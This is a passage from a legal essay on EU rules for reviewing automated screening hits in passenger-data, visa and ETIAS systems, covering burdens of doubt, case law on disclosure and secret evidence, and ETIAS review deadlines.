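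A rule that resolves doubt in the person's favour can also encourage officials to keep investigating until no doubt remains. Fernández de Angulo (2026) points out that the reform moved medical examinations to the end of the procedure rather than abolishing them, and that its preamble lets authorities use more invasive methods if the first ones don't suffice. The young person therefore gets the benefit of the doubt only after officials have tried to resolve it.

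The other default concerns statements without evidence. A man who deserted from an army, for example, seldom has a document to prove it. Under Article 4(5) of the Qualification Regulation, the authority may not demand further evidence for such a statement if he has made a genuine effort to support his claim, submitted everything he had and explained what is missing. His account must also be coherent and plausible and must not contradict the available information, and he must be generally credible, which depends partly on when he applied. According to the text on Lexaris, a legal database, this regulation has applied since 1 July 2026 and keeps the rule in the same article as the directive it replaced.

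This is a conditional benefit of the doubt. The applicant starts with the burden of proof, but good conduct and a credible story can make up for missing documents. Under the same regulation, an authority that wants to withdraw refugee status bears the burden and must "demonstrate", on an individual basis, that the person no longer qualifies or never did.

| Question in doubt | Who loses if the doubt remains | Rule |
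|---|---|---|
| Is there anything to suspect this air passenger of? | The passenger unit, which must hold back the hit | Paragraph 204 of *Ligue des droits humains* |
| Will the visa applicant leave in time? | The applicant, if the doubt is reasonable | Visa Code, Article 32(1)(b) |
| Did the holder of a visa meet the conditions when it was issued? | The authority, unless it is evident that they didn't | Visa Code, Article 34(1) |
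| Is the asylum seeker under 18? | The state, which must assume so | Asylum Procedures Regulation, Article 25(2) |
| Is an unsupported statement true? | The applicant, unless the conditions are met | Qualification Regulation, Article 4(5) |
| Has a refugee ceased to qualify? | The authority | Qualification Regulation, Article 14(4) |

No single principle explains the whole table. When doubt remains, the decision usually goes against a person who is asking for something, or against an authority that is intervening or taking something away. *Kadi II*, in which the EU had to prove its reasons for a sanctions listing, fits this pattern. The rule on age doesn't, because asylum seekers are asking for protection and still get the benefit of the doubt about their age. There the legislature evidently gave more weight to which mistake would be worse than to who was asking.

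### One unresolved hit, five possible rules

Suppose the airline's second transmission fills some of the gaps in the woman's booking. Her name and birth year match the alert, which gives no exact date of birth. But she is travelling on a Moroccan passport, and the alert describes a Tunisian citizen. The officer has asked the authority that supplied the alert about this but has had no reply.

How suspicious this is depends mostly on how common her name is. Suppose a country screens 50 million passengers a year and the wanted woman flies there once that year. If one passenger in 10,000 shares her name and one in 50 shares her year of birth, about 100 other passengers will match on both, so roughly one such hit in 100 is right. If only one passenger in ten million shares her name, another passenger will match on both about once in ten years, and about ten hits in eleven are right.

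The different nationality lowers both figures but doesn't rule out a match, since people hold two passports, use false ones or are recorded incorrectly in databases. If the nationality differs in a tenth of correct hits and in half of the wrong ones, the chance that she is the wanted woman falls to about 1 in 500 for the common name and 2 in 3 for the rare one. These figures are invented, but they show why merely counting matching details isn't a good test of suspicion.

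A unit could choose among at least five rules for such a case: release her, treat the hit as confirmed (which would mean refusing a visa application), send the file to a second reviewer, ask her, or act provisionally.

| Rule | What happens to her | Is it strictly necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The officer dismisses the hit | Yes, since there is no further interference |
| Treat as confirmed | Police act as if she were the wanted woman | No, because a passport check would be less intrusive |
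| Second reviewer | A colleague examines the same file | Only if the colleague can add something |
| Ask her | She explains the difference | Usually, if someone may lawfully approach her |
| Act provisionally | Police check her identity and nothing more | Yes with a reasonable suspicion, otherwise no |

In the example with the common name, paragraph 204 supports release. A 1 in 500 chance that this woman is the suspect is hard to call a reasonable suspicion of her, however strong the suspicion against her namesake.

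A mistaken release is less final than the police will argue. Border guards will check her passport against SIS when she arrives, with better data than the airline had. The unit also still has her booking, which the police can request later if new circumstances justify it (paragraph 218). A late reply confirming that she is the wanted woman would surely qualify. In general a court or an independent authority must approve such a request first, though in urgent cases approval can come afterwards (paragraph 223).

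Treating every unresolved hit as confirmed would catch her if she were the wanted woman, but among hits of the common-name type it would also catch about 500 innocent people for each correct one. It would most affect people whose names are common among those under alert. If many of these people belong to one ethnic group, the unit might have reason to believe that its screening discriminates, and paragraph 204 would then require it to hold back the results.

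A second reviewer is useful if the doubt is about judgment, as with most profile hits, or if a senior officer can open databases that the first reviewer can't. Here the missing fact isn't available in the unit, so a colleague will probably be just as unsure. Escalation also needs a default for when the two reviewers disagree. The AI Act sets one for biometric identification, where the authority may act only if two people confirm the result.

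Asking the woman would often be quickest. EU law already provides for this in other settings. An official who isn't sure whether someone is applying for asylum must ask that person expressly, and a consulate may call a visa applicant for an interview. But a passenger unit is office-based and normally never meets the passengers. To have someone question her at the gate, it would have to tell the police or border guards about the hit, which paragraph 204 prohibits without a reasonable suspicion. The unit therefore can't use the easiest way to clear an innocent passenger when the grounds for suspecting her are weakest. A call before departure would avoid involving the police but might warn someone who really is wanted.

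With the rare name, there is probably a reasonable suspicion, so the unit may forward the hit. Strict necessity then affects the next steps. The officer should record that the nationality differs and that the other authority hasn't replied. Before considering an arrest, the police should compare her passport and, if they have them, her photograph or fingerprints with the alert. If this takes ten minutes, it is hard to think of anything less intrusive that would work as well. If she is a family member of an EU citizen and has a right to enter, the authorities can't use the hit to restrict that right beyond what the ordinary free-movement and border rules allow (paragraph 181).

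Some governments have considered acting on hits before resolving them. According to Agence Europe, the Czech note of September 2022 raised the idea of automatically comparing data from all flights within the EU with alerts, and using feedback from the competent authorities to eliminate false positives afterwards. But those authorities can give feedback only on hits they have received, and under paragraph 204 the unit must remove baseless hits before sending any to them.

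### Questions without an answer

No ruling explains how likely it must be that a hit concerns the right person. Paragraph 204 refers to a suspicion "to the requisite legal standard" without specifying that standard or who sets it. The cases at 1 in 500 and 2 in 3 are fairly easy to decide. At one in ten, two conscientious units could disagree, and neither would clearly be wrong. The unit's review criteria could set a threshold, at least in words, but the Court hasn't required one.

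The law doesn't settle what the other authority's silence means either. For some visa applications, a Member State must consult another one first, and it may assume there is no objection if no reply comes within seven calendar days, according to *Prior Consultations and Information* from the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The SIS rule on residence permits works similarly. The same assumption doesn't fit an unanswered question about a hit, because an alert for arrest is already a request to act, and a slow reply from a night shift doesn't withdraw it. But silence doesn't make the passenger any more likely to be the wanted woman. The sensible reading is that silence changes nothing, so the unit still needs a reasonable suspicion based on what it already has.

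Doubts about the record are harder to resolve. The principle of mutual trust suggests that the officer may presume an alert is valid, but the rulings on Spain and Hungary show that an authority can't always rely on someone else's conclusion. A workable compromise would be to trust the alert unless there is a specific reason not to, such as that it has expired. No court has yet adopted this approach for passenger data.

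It is unclear whether the lack of an innocent explanation for a profile hit can itself create a suspicion. A passenger who paid cash and took an unusual route may have a good reason that does not appear in the booking. Since nobody has asked her, holding the missing explanation against her seems unfair and would put the burden back on her. But the Court also requires the profiles to target people who might reasonably be suspected (paragraph 198), and a government could argue that anyone who fits a good profile is suspicious enough.

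The PNR Directive also sets no limit on how long the police may hold someone while they wait for an answer. At an airport gate, the limit comes from national police law and the right to liberty in Article 6 of the Charter, neither of which specifies a number of minutes. Asylum law, by contrast, sets a time limit for postponing a decision when the situation in an applicant's home country is temporarily unclear. The authority must review the situation at least every four months and decide within 21 months.

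## What must the person be told, and what can a court check?

Suppose the unit forwards the hit, and police meet the woman from Casablanca at the gate. They question her for an hour and let her go once her fingerprints show that she isn't the woman in the alert. She misses a connecting train and hires a lawyer, who asks the unit what its officer did. If the file contains only a name, a time and the word "confirmed", nobody can tell whether the officer noticed that the nationalities differed, so the lawyer can't contest the officer's reasoning and a judge can't examine it.

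Article 47 of the Charter guarantees an effective remedy before a court, so it affects how officers must record a review as well as what happens afterwards. The right to an effective remedy predates the Charter. In *Heylens* (1987), the French authorities had refused to recognise a Belgian football trainer's diploma, citing a committee's opinion that gave no reasons. The Court held that people must be able to find out the reasons for such a decision. Otherwise they can't defend their rights or judge whether it's worth suing, and the court can't review whether the decision was lawful.

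### Two visas refused because another state objected

In June 2017 an Egyptian man, R.N.N.S., applied for a Dutch visa to visit his future parents-in-law. The Visa Code lets Member States require consultation on applicants from certain countries, and Hungary objected. The Dutch foreign minister refused the visa 12 days after the application. K.A., a Syrian woman living in Saudi Arabia, applied in January 2018 to visit her children in the Netherlands. The minister also refused her visa, because Germany had objected.

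Each applicant received a standard form with 11 boxes, on which the minister had ticked the sixth. According to that box, one or more Member States considered the applicant a threat to public policy, internal security, public health or international relations. The form didn't name the state or specify the threat.

K.A. guessed that Germany was responsible and asked the minister to find out why. The minister rejected her complaint and argued in court that the Visa Code didn't require this. R.N.N.S. learned about Hungary's role only during his court case. He then contacted Hungarian diplomats in several countries, but none of them explained the objection.

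In *R.N.N.S. and K.A. v Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2020), the Court held that a state that refuses a visa for this reason must tell the applicant:

- which state objected
- the specific ground for refusal
- "where appropriate", the essence of the reasons for the objection
- which authority can explain the remedies available in the objecting state

The Court relied on Article 47 and the general principle of good administration (paragraphs 34 and 45). It did not explain when giving the essence of the reasons is appropriate, so a state that wants to withhold information has some room to argue about what it must disclose.

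The Court also divided judicial review between the Dutch and Hungarian courts. The Dutch court must examine all the facts and law in the file, not just whether the minister ticked a valid box (paragraph 48). Because the authorities have broad discretion over visas, the Dutch court checks whether the decision has "a sufficiently solid factual basis" and is free of manifest error (paragraph 49). It can also check whether the objection concerns this applicant (paragraph 51). But it can't decide whether Hungary was right to object, which is a matter for the Hungarian courts.

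Frasca comments that this division complicates the right to a remedy. An Egyptian who wants to visit relatives in the Netherlands may need a lawyer in Budapest. The Court softened this a little by requiring the Netherlands to make sure that his appeal can't be finally rejected before he has had a practical chance to exercise his rights. The Dutch authorities could, for example, request information from Hungary or let the Hungarian authority take part in the Dutch proceedings (paragraph 54).

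When a person is matched against a record, the division between courts roughly follows the reviewer's two tasks. A court in the reviewer's country can check whether the officer identified the right person, but a court elsewhere may have to decide whether the record is sound. SIS alerts are easier to challenge because Article 54 of Regulation 2018/1861 lets people bring an action about an alert on them in any Member State.

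### What an air passenger must be able to understand

In *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court distinguished between what a passenger can learn from the authorities and what she can see in court. Under paragraph 210, the authorities needn't show her during the administrative procedure the criteria in their risk profiles or the programs that apply them. But she must be able to understand how they work, so that she can decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to sue. The same holds for the criteria that officers use to review hits. A unit that never wrote review criteria has nothing to explain to her, which is a second problem with not having them.

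It isn't obvious how someone can understand how criteria work without knowing what they are. For a match against a record, it would probably be enough for the unit to tell her that it compares names and birth dates with police alerts, and that an officer must find further points of agreement before forwarding a hit. For a profile hit, the unit could explain that the system flags unusual combinations of route, payment and luggage, and that an officer then looks for an innocent explanation. This is much less useful if she suspects discrimination, because she needs to know which route triggered the hit to tell whether it stands in for ethnic origin.

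Paragraph 211 partly solves this once the passenger is in court. The judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence behind the decision, and so must the passenger, except where State security is at stake. But she has to decide whether to sue before she sees the material that would show whether she has a case.

A passenger may not know that a computer was involved, and if she thinks the police stopped her at random, she has no reason to ask what criteria were used. Karaiskou and Vavoula, in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, infer from paragraphs 210 and 211 of the judgment that the authorities must tell people when a decision followed automated processing, unless an exception in the Law Enforcement Directive applies. The Court didn't expressly impose this duty, but the inference is convincing.

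### When the evidence is secret

The leading case on secret evidence is *ZZ* (C-300/11), which the Court decided in June 2013. ZZ had French and Algerian nationality and had lived in the United Kingdom since 1990 with his British wife and their children. In 2005, while he was in Algeria, the Home Secretary cancelled his right of residence on grounds of public security. Border officials turned him away when he came back the following year.

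He appealed to a British tribunal that can hear evidence in his absence. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, saw the secret material and argued on his behalf, but generally couldn't discuss it with him after seeing it. The tribunal dismissed his appeal and gave most of its reasons in a closed judgment that he couldn't read.

The Court didn't prohibit secret evidence, but it limited its use in stages:

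1. The authority must prove to the court that disclosure would actually harm State security. The court may not presume it.
2. If the authority fails to prove this and still refuses to disclose the material, the court must decide the case on what the person has seen.
3. If the authority does prove it, the evidence may stay secret, but the person must in any event learn the essence of the grounds.
4. The court must consider whether the secrecy makes the evidence less reliable, since the person couldn't answer it.

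The difference between grounds and evidence matters here. If the police suspected our passenger of carrying cash for a trafficking network, that would be a ground. An informant's name or a recording of a phone call would be evidence. Without knowing the ground, she can't explain that the cash was for her sister's wedding.

In *GM*, the Court also required the Hungarian authorities to tell a Syrian man whose refugee status they had withdrawn at least the substance of the grounds against him. That makes it harder for a government to argue that an ordinary traveller is entitled to less than ZZ, who was an EU citizen with a right of residence and whose case partly concerned free-movement law.

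### What counts as an explanation

An authority can disclose a lot of information without explaining its decision. The Court dealt with this problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet suggested that she couldn't afford it. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing.

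An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this wasn't enough, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already complied. CK sued again. The court in Vienna appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule over about a year.

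The Court instead held that the GDPR gives CK "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result (paragraph 57). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, because most people couldn't understand either (paragraph 59). The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from this duty (paragraph 61).

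The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result (paragraph 62). For instance, CK might learn that she would have passed if she had lived at the same address for three years longer. If the Vienna court finds that the favourable score the company sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal, the company must also explain why (paragraph 65).

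Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company can't settle this question itself and must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see (paragraph 74). Austrian law excluded access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow this, because the interests must be weighed case by case (paragraph 75). A police unit that bought its screening software from a private supplier should therefore expect a judge to reject a blanket claim of commercial secrecy, at least by analogy.

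The rest of the ruling is harder to transfer to passengers. It concerns decisions based solely on automated processing under the GDPR, whereas an officer reviews every hit in a passenger unit. The Law Enforcement Directive, which governs the unit, gives people access to their data but doesn't mention the logic of the processing. The Court's suggestion of explaining how different data would have changed the result also conflicts with paragraph 210 of *Ligue des droits humains*. If the unit told a passenger that paying by card would have avoided the hit, it would reveal the criterion that paragraph 210 allows it to withhold. The unit could give that kind of explanation in court under paragraph 211, but probably doesn't have to give it earlier.

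### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a human has reviewed. It applies when the deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give that person clear and meaningful explanations of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the main elements of the decision.

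This is closer than the GDPR right to what the woman's lawyer needs. To explain the system's role, the unit would have to describe how much the officer relied on it. If officers forward whatever the software flags, an accurate explanation would support a claim that nobody reviewed the hit.

However, the article covers only AI, so it may not apply to a plain comparison of names. EU and national law can restrict it, and it does not apply where EU law already provides the same right. It also requires that the deployer take the decision. The passenger unit uses the software, but the police decide to stop the passenger, so a government could argue that nobody has to give her an explanation. A lawyer would respond by citing *SCHUFA*, in which the Court refused to let two organisations avoid their duties by dividing a decision between them. That is a good argument, but *SCHUFA* concerned a different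 law.

It is also unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet, because the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems.

### The ETIAS refusal form

Travellers refused under ETIAS will receive more information than R.N.N.S. and K.A. did. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/102* (2022), which the European Commission adopted 14 months after their case, contains the refusal form, on which the official must select at least one ground. Some grounds are specific, such as a missed interview or a passport that a named country has reported stolen. Others are broad, namely "security risk", "illegal immigration risk" and "high epidemic risk".

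The official must also complete a field headed "Statement of relevant facts and additional reasoning underlying the decision", and the software won't produce the form until someone has filled it in. If another Member State gave a negative opinion, the form includes the name of that state and, where applicable, notice of the applicant's right to appeal against the opinion there. It ends with the name and signature of the person who took the decision.

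This is an improvement, but software can check only that the field isn't empty. An official who ticks "security risk" and writes "the applicant poses a security risk" passes this check without giving a reason. Karaiskou and Vavoula also note that the form doesn't show whether a risk profile was involved, so an applicant may never learn that she has to argue against one.

The refusal form has a space for the country that entered an SIS alert for refusal of entry and stay. The forms for annulling and revoking an authorisation have such a space for a passport reported as lost or stolen, but not for this kind of alert. Someone who loses an authorisation because of such an alert may therefore learn less than someone who was refused one. The official can fill this small gap by naming the country in the field for reasons and, after *R.N.N.S. and K.A.*, probably should.

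In early November 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, announced guidance from the ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board. According to *Protecting Applicants' Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch* (Riehle, 2025), the guidance covers clear reasons, access to the file and transparency when a decision relies on sensitive data or profiling. It draws on Article 47 and the Court's case law.

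The Board has five members, including representatives of the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights and of the European Data Protection Board (Frontex's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board*). Its role is advisory, so an official doesn't break the law merely by ignoring its guidance. But a judge could reasonably ask why an authority gave less explanation than the EU's own expert body recommended. National authorities were still studying the guidance in December 2025.

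### Must the officer's own reasoning be disclosed?

Most of these rules concern the computer's contribution. Karaiskou and Vavoula argue that the person must also learn how the officer reasoned, on both the law and the facts. Reasons must be specific enough for someone to understand the decision against them, so in their view the authority must explain the automated result in the individual case, including which data led to it. But explaining an algorithm might not legally justify a decision. A statistical link between an applicant's age, city and occupation and earlier overstays doesn't establish that this applicant will overstay. A lawful decision must therefore rest on something in the officer's reasoning, and the authority should disclose that reasoning.

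I find this persuasive for ETIAS and visa refusals, where the official who reviews the hit also takes the decision. It is less clear for air passengers, because the officer in Brussels only forwards a hit and the police decide what to do with it. Still, paragraph 211 covers all the grounds for the decision, and the officer's conclusion is surely one of them if the police stopped the woman because of it, even if they argue that only their own reasons count.

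The existing rulings don't fully support the argument either. In *R.N.N.S. and K.A.*, the Court required only the essence of the reasons, and only where appropriate. Paragraph 210 also allows an authority to withhold its review criteria during the administrative procedure, and an officer's full note might reveal them. The Court has therefore not given people a right to read the whole note before they sue.

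Disclosure may also make officers less candid. An officer who knows that a passenger's lawyer will read the note may leave out "I'm not certain about this one", although the police need that warning. But a judge can't detect a superficial review if all the notes are secret. An authority could reduce the risk to candour by making clear that staff won't get into trouble for recording doubts.

Governments will mainly object on security grounds. The risk that smugglers will adapt can justify keeping some criteria secret, but it rarely justifies hiding how the officer applied them to one person. The unit would not help any smuggler by telling the woman that her name and birth year matched an alert.

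The exception in paragraph 211 is also limited to State security. Karaiskou and Vavoula argue that it might cover profiling aimed at terrorism, but not broader public security concerns. They fear that some countries will treat every border database as a security tool and refuse access too readily. Their reading fits the Court's wording, but it leaves a problem with ordinary crime. Disclosing a hit that concerns an ongoing drug investigation could warn the suspects, even though State security isn't at stake.

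The Law Enforcement Directive lets Member States restrict access to personal data to protect such investigations. The person can then ask the supervisory authority to check the data on her behalf. In 2023, in another case involving the Ligue des droits humains (C-333/22), the Court held that she must be able to challenge the result of that check before a court, even though her own access to the data is restricted.

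### What must the file contain?

The passenger can't prove that a review was empty if the unit holds all the evidence. The Court dealt with a similar imbalance in a case involving Frontex. According to the Institute of Race Relations, a British research organisation, the Court found that the General Court, the EU's lower court, had failed to ensure effective judicial review. The General Court hadn't adapted the burden of proof and had refrained from examining evidence Frontex held. By analogy, a Belgian judge shouldn't dismiss the passenger's claim merely because she can't produce the unit's log.

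The log helps only if it records what the officer checked and found. A note about her hit that reads "Hit reviewed and confirmed, 14:32" gives only the outcome and the time. A more useful note would read "Surname and birth year agree. Alert says Tunisian, passport Moroccan. Asked issuing state at 13:05, no reply. Surname rare. Forwarded for identity check only." An officer needs perhaps a minute to write this, and a judge can assess every part of it. The judge might still decide, as a remedy should allow, that the officer was wrong.

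The officer should write the note before forwarding the hit. *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* allows an authority to give its reasons on request, so they needn't always appear in the decision. But reasons written after a complaint are weak evidence of what the officer thought at the time.

No ruling sets out everything a file must contain. The duty to document all processing and paragraph 211 provide the basis, and the details below are inferences from what a judge would need to distinguish real review from a formality:

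1. The data that the computer compared, and the record or profile rule that produced the hit, as they stood that day. Without them, nobody can repeat the check.
2. The review criteria in force at the time, including any instruction on when to dismiss a hit.
3. The further information that the officer consulted, such as the full alert or a photograph. If the officer opened nothing beyond the hit, the judge should know that too.
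4. Any question to the supplying authority and its reply, or a note that none came.
5. The facts that counted against the hit as well as those that supported it, and why the officer gave more weight to one side.
6. The officer's name, when the officer opened and closed the file, and whether the officer had the power to dismiss the hit alone. Four seconds between opening and closing would be hard to explain.
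7. What the unit passed on to the police, including any doubts.
8. What the authority told the person, what it withheld, and the specific reason for each omission.

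## Do the EU's travel and visa screening systems meet these requirements?

Moroccan citizens normally need a visa to fly to Brussels, so a consulate has probably examined the woman from Casablanca before her airline sends her booking to the police. Brazilian and British tourists need no visa, and ETIAS is meant to screen them instead. The ETIAS legislation regulates review in much more detail than the PNR Directive does, with deadlines, a duty to consult and a rule for cases of doubt. It therefore shows how far legislation can set out the review requirements that the Court had to read into the PNR Directive.

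### Are the systems running?

ETIAS isn't running yet. In December 2025 eu-LISA, the EU agency that builds the border databases, was aiming to launch it by the end of 2026. EU authorities later removed that date from the official website, according to The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes*, and on 12 August Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported an indefinite delay. Corry (2026), in *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely*, attributed the delay to technical failures in the Entry/Exit System and expected eu-LISA's management board to discuss a revised plan in September. In mid-October Corry reported there was still no date, and the Commission gave a similar answer in Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*.

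The ETIAS application website isn't open, so any site that sells an authorisation today is a scam. Corry reports that Frontex and a travel agents' association have found more than 150 fraudulent sites. Since nobody has been able to apply, there are no figures on hits or manual processing. Frontex must publish the first ones by 31 March of the year after ETIAS launches.

Consulates have used VIS for years, but the automated screening that the legislature added in 2021 has its own start date. The status of this screening is harder to establish than that of ETIAS, and there seem to be no published figures on its hits either.

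### How an application produces a hit

Suppose Ana Silva, a 34-year-old nurse from São Paulo, wants to spend a week in Lisbon. She fills in an online form with her name, date and place of birth, parents' first names, passport details, address, education and type of job, and pays €20. The system approves her application automatically if it finds no problems.

It first compares her data with databases. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/1152* (2021), which amended the ETIAS procedure, lists 15 such checks. They include whether her passport is reported stolen, whether SIS contains an alert on her, whether she has overstayed before and whether a Member State has refused her a visa. A hit occurs if "all or some" of her data match a record "fully or partially". The Commission must specify how close the match has to be, and a loose standard would flag many people with common names such as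 Ana Silva.

The system also checks applicants against the ETIAS watchlist, which covers people suspected of terrorism or serious crime and people whom Europol or a Member State has reasonable grounds to believe will commit such offences. Under the ETIAS Regulation, an entry can consist of a single detail, such as a surname, a phone number or an IP address. An entry with only the surname "Silva" would flag many Brazilians. To prevent this, whoever makes the entry must first decide whether the information is accurate and important enough, and estimate how many more applications would need manual processing as a result. They must also review each entry at least once a year.

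Finally, the screening rules compare Ana's age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and job group with risk indicators written by the ETIAS Central Unit at Frontex. These indicators may never be based solely on sex or age, and may never use information that reveals characteristics such as ethnic origin or religion, but they may use nationality.

The Commission defines the underlying risks partly from statistics, including abnormal rates of ETIAS refusals in a particular group. If reviewers refuse nurses from São Paulo too readily, that group's refusal rate rises, which can justify an indicator that flags more of them. A careless review could therefore harm later applicants as well as the person refused.

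### The check at Frontex

A hit goes to the Central Unit, whose staff have 12 hours to compare the application with the data behind the hit. If the alert is for a different Ana Silva, born in 1961, they delete the hit, and the system approves the application unless there is another hit. If the data correspond, or "doubts remain" about the applicant's identity, then under Article 22 of the European Union's ETIAS Regulation the file goes to a National Unit for a fuller assessment. Doubt about her identity therefore delays her application at this stage but doesn't lead to a refusal.

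The check should remove many mistaken identities, but it does little when the system flags someone for matching a profile. In Ana's case, Frontex staff can confirm the undisputed facts that she is 34, a nurse and from São Paulo.

Since the 2021 amendment, watchlist hits have gone straight to a National Unit, bypassing the Central Unit. This presumably keeps sensitive police information away from Frontex staff, but it also removes one of two chances to notice that the system has matched the wrong person, for hits that involve very serious suspicions.

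The Central Unit must record who checked each hit, the outcome and the justification. It must also send the Commission and eu-LISA periodic reports on false hits from the database checks. These reports could show which databases produce the most false hits, but the reporting duty doesn't cover the watchlist or the risk indicators.

### Who decides, and how quickly?

The file next goes to a National Unit, which may not be Portugal's. If a German alert caused the only hit, Germany handles the application. If several states supplied data, the state with the most recent arrest alert handles it or, if there is no arrest alert, the state with the most recent alert refusing entry. A profile hit has no supplying state, so Ana's application would go to Portugal, where she intends to stay first.

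Giving the file to the supplying state solves much of the consultation problem, because the reviewer can ask colleagues why the alert exists. The disadvantage is that Germany checks its own work. The officer in Brussels, who reviews other countries' alerts, is more independent but has less information.

The National Unit has better information than a passenger unit. Since 2021 its staff have had a legal right to open the relevant records in SIS, VIS and the Entry/Exit System. If a profile suggests that Ana might overstay, the reviewer can look up her earlier trips and see that she always left on time. This won't help a first-time visitor, and it won't help much with trips before October 2025, when the Entry/Exit System started.

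For a profile hit, Article 26(6) requires an individual assessment. If a hit comes from the EU's index of foreign nationals with criminal convictions and there is no alert refusing the applicant entry, the law requires the unit to give "particular consideration" to the lack of such an alert. If no state thought the conviction serious enough to ban her from entering, that counts in her favour.

The unit normally has to decide within 96 hours of the application. If another Member State also supplied data behind a hit, the Central Unit automatically starts a consultation, and that state has 60 hours to give a reasoned opinion. Silence counts as a positive opinion. A single negative opinion from a consulted state obliges the unit to refuse, although the applicant may still get an authorisation limited to certain countries. The same deadline and rule on silence apply to Europol, but the unit can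 overrule its negative opinion if it records why.

If the Central Unit takes its full 12 hours and the consulted state its full 60, the responsible unit has only 24 of the 96 hours left after the opinion arrives. The deadline also runs through weekends, so a unit that closes on Saturday and Sunday would lose half of the 96 hours on an application submitted on Friday evening. The Central Unit must work around the clock, but the article on National Units requires only that Member States give them adequate resources to meet the deadlines.

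The unit can get more time by asking Ana for information or documents, which she must supply within 10 days. Its requests must come from a predetermined list. If serious doubts about her answers remain, it may invite her to an interview as a last resort. The nearest consulate usually conducts the interview, but she must have the option of a video call if that consulate is more than 500 km away.

| Step | Who must act | Time limit | If they do nothing |
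|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the hit, Article 22 | Central Unit | 12 hours | No stated effect |
| Consultation, Articles 28 and 29 | The other state or Europol | 60 hours | Counts as a positive opinion |
| First decision or request for information, Articles 30 and 32 | National Unit | 96 hours after the application | No stated effect |
| Request for information, Article 27 | The applicant | 10 days | The unit refuses |
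| Invitation to an interview, Article 27 | National Unit | 72 hours after the applicant's reply | No interview |
| Interview, Article 27 | The applicant | 10 days after the invitation | The unit refuses |
| Final decision, Article 32 | National Unit | 96 hours after the reply, or 48 hours after the interview | No stated effect |

If everyone uses all the time allowed, an application with an interview takes 29 days, so Ana should apply well before she buys a ticket, especially because her name is so common.

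Ana will be refused if she doesn't reply, whereas another state's failure to reply counts in her favour. She could miss her trip because an email went to her spam folder. The difference is partly justified, because the applicant asked for the authorisation and often has the missing information. Still, the unit would be refusing her without having established that she poses a risk.

The binding veto goes further than the Court's rulings on consultation. In the Hungarian cases, the Court objected to authorities having to follow a security opinion without knowing the reasons for it. An ETIAS opinion must contain reasons, and the responsible unit can read them, but it can't reject the opinion even if the reasons are weak. The veto is probably lawful, since the Court accepted in *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* that one state's objection can block a visa. But when a state uses the veto, the reviewer has no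 influence on the outcome, and a court in the objecting state may have to review the objection.

### What happens if doubt remains?

The European Union's ETIAS Regulation gives reviewers an option for doubtful cases that the PNR Directive lacks. Under Article 36(2), a National Unit that doubts whether it has sufficient reasons to refuse may issue the authorisation with a flag recommending that border guards carry out a second-line check, a more thorough examination away from the normal passport queue. Only border authorities can see the flag, and the system deletes it once they have checked the traveller and recorded the entry.

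Suppose the German alert gives only a surname and a date of birth, both matching Ana's. After asking her for documents, the reviewer still can't tell whether she is the person Germany wants to keep out. A flag lets her travel and leaves her identity to be checked by people who can inspect her passport, speak to her and perhaps compare her fingerprints with the alert. This resembles the provisional identity check that seems preferable for air passengers under the strict necessity test.

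This rule is incomplete, though, because the unit "shall have the possibility" to use a flag but doesn't have to. Other provisions suggest that the unit cannot refuse merely because it is unsure. Under Article 36(1), it must issue the authorisation if its examination shows no "factual indications or reasonable grounds based on factual indications" that the person poses a risk. Article 37 provides for refusal when the applicant "poses" a risk, not when she might pose one. The definition of a travel authorisation also includes one issued "although doubt remains" about the reasons for refusal. These provisions are probably best read as requiring a unit without enough evidence to issue the authorisation and letting it choose whether to add a flag, but no court has ruled on this.

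The same reading helps people with profile hits. A statistic about nurses from São Paulo doesn't show what Ana intends to do. If the reviewer finds no other evidence, there is arguably no factual indication about her, so the unit must approve her application. The individual assessment in Article 26(6) would add almost nothing if an abnormal overstay rate were enough of a fact by itself, as a government might argue.

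The unit must refuse, however, if it has "reasonable and serious doubts" about the authenticity of Ana's data, the reliability of her statements or the documents she submits. These doubts can be hard to separate from those that lead to a flag. If Ana spells her birthplace slightly differently from her passport, one reviewer may see an ordinary mistake and flag her, while another may see unreliable data and refuse.

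A flag also has drawbacks. Ana doesn't know about it, buys her flight and may still be turned back in Lisbon, because the authorisation gives her no automatic right to enter. A reviewer with two hours left and a difficult file may also be tempted to flag her without further research. The Commission has to adopt criteria for flags, which could limit this. A more helpful type of flag lets border guards know that a reviewer has already found the hit to be false, but it is also optional.

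### When the reviewer has to refuse

For the most serious hits, the reviewer has little to decide. If SIS contains an alert refusing Ana entry and stay, or reports her passport as lost, stolen or invalid, the National Unit must refuse her application. Once the reviewer is satisfied that the record concerns her or her passport, the nature of the alert and her reasons for travelling make no difference.

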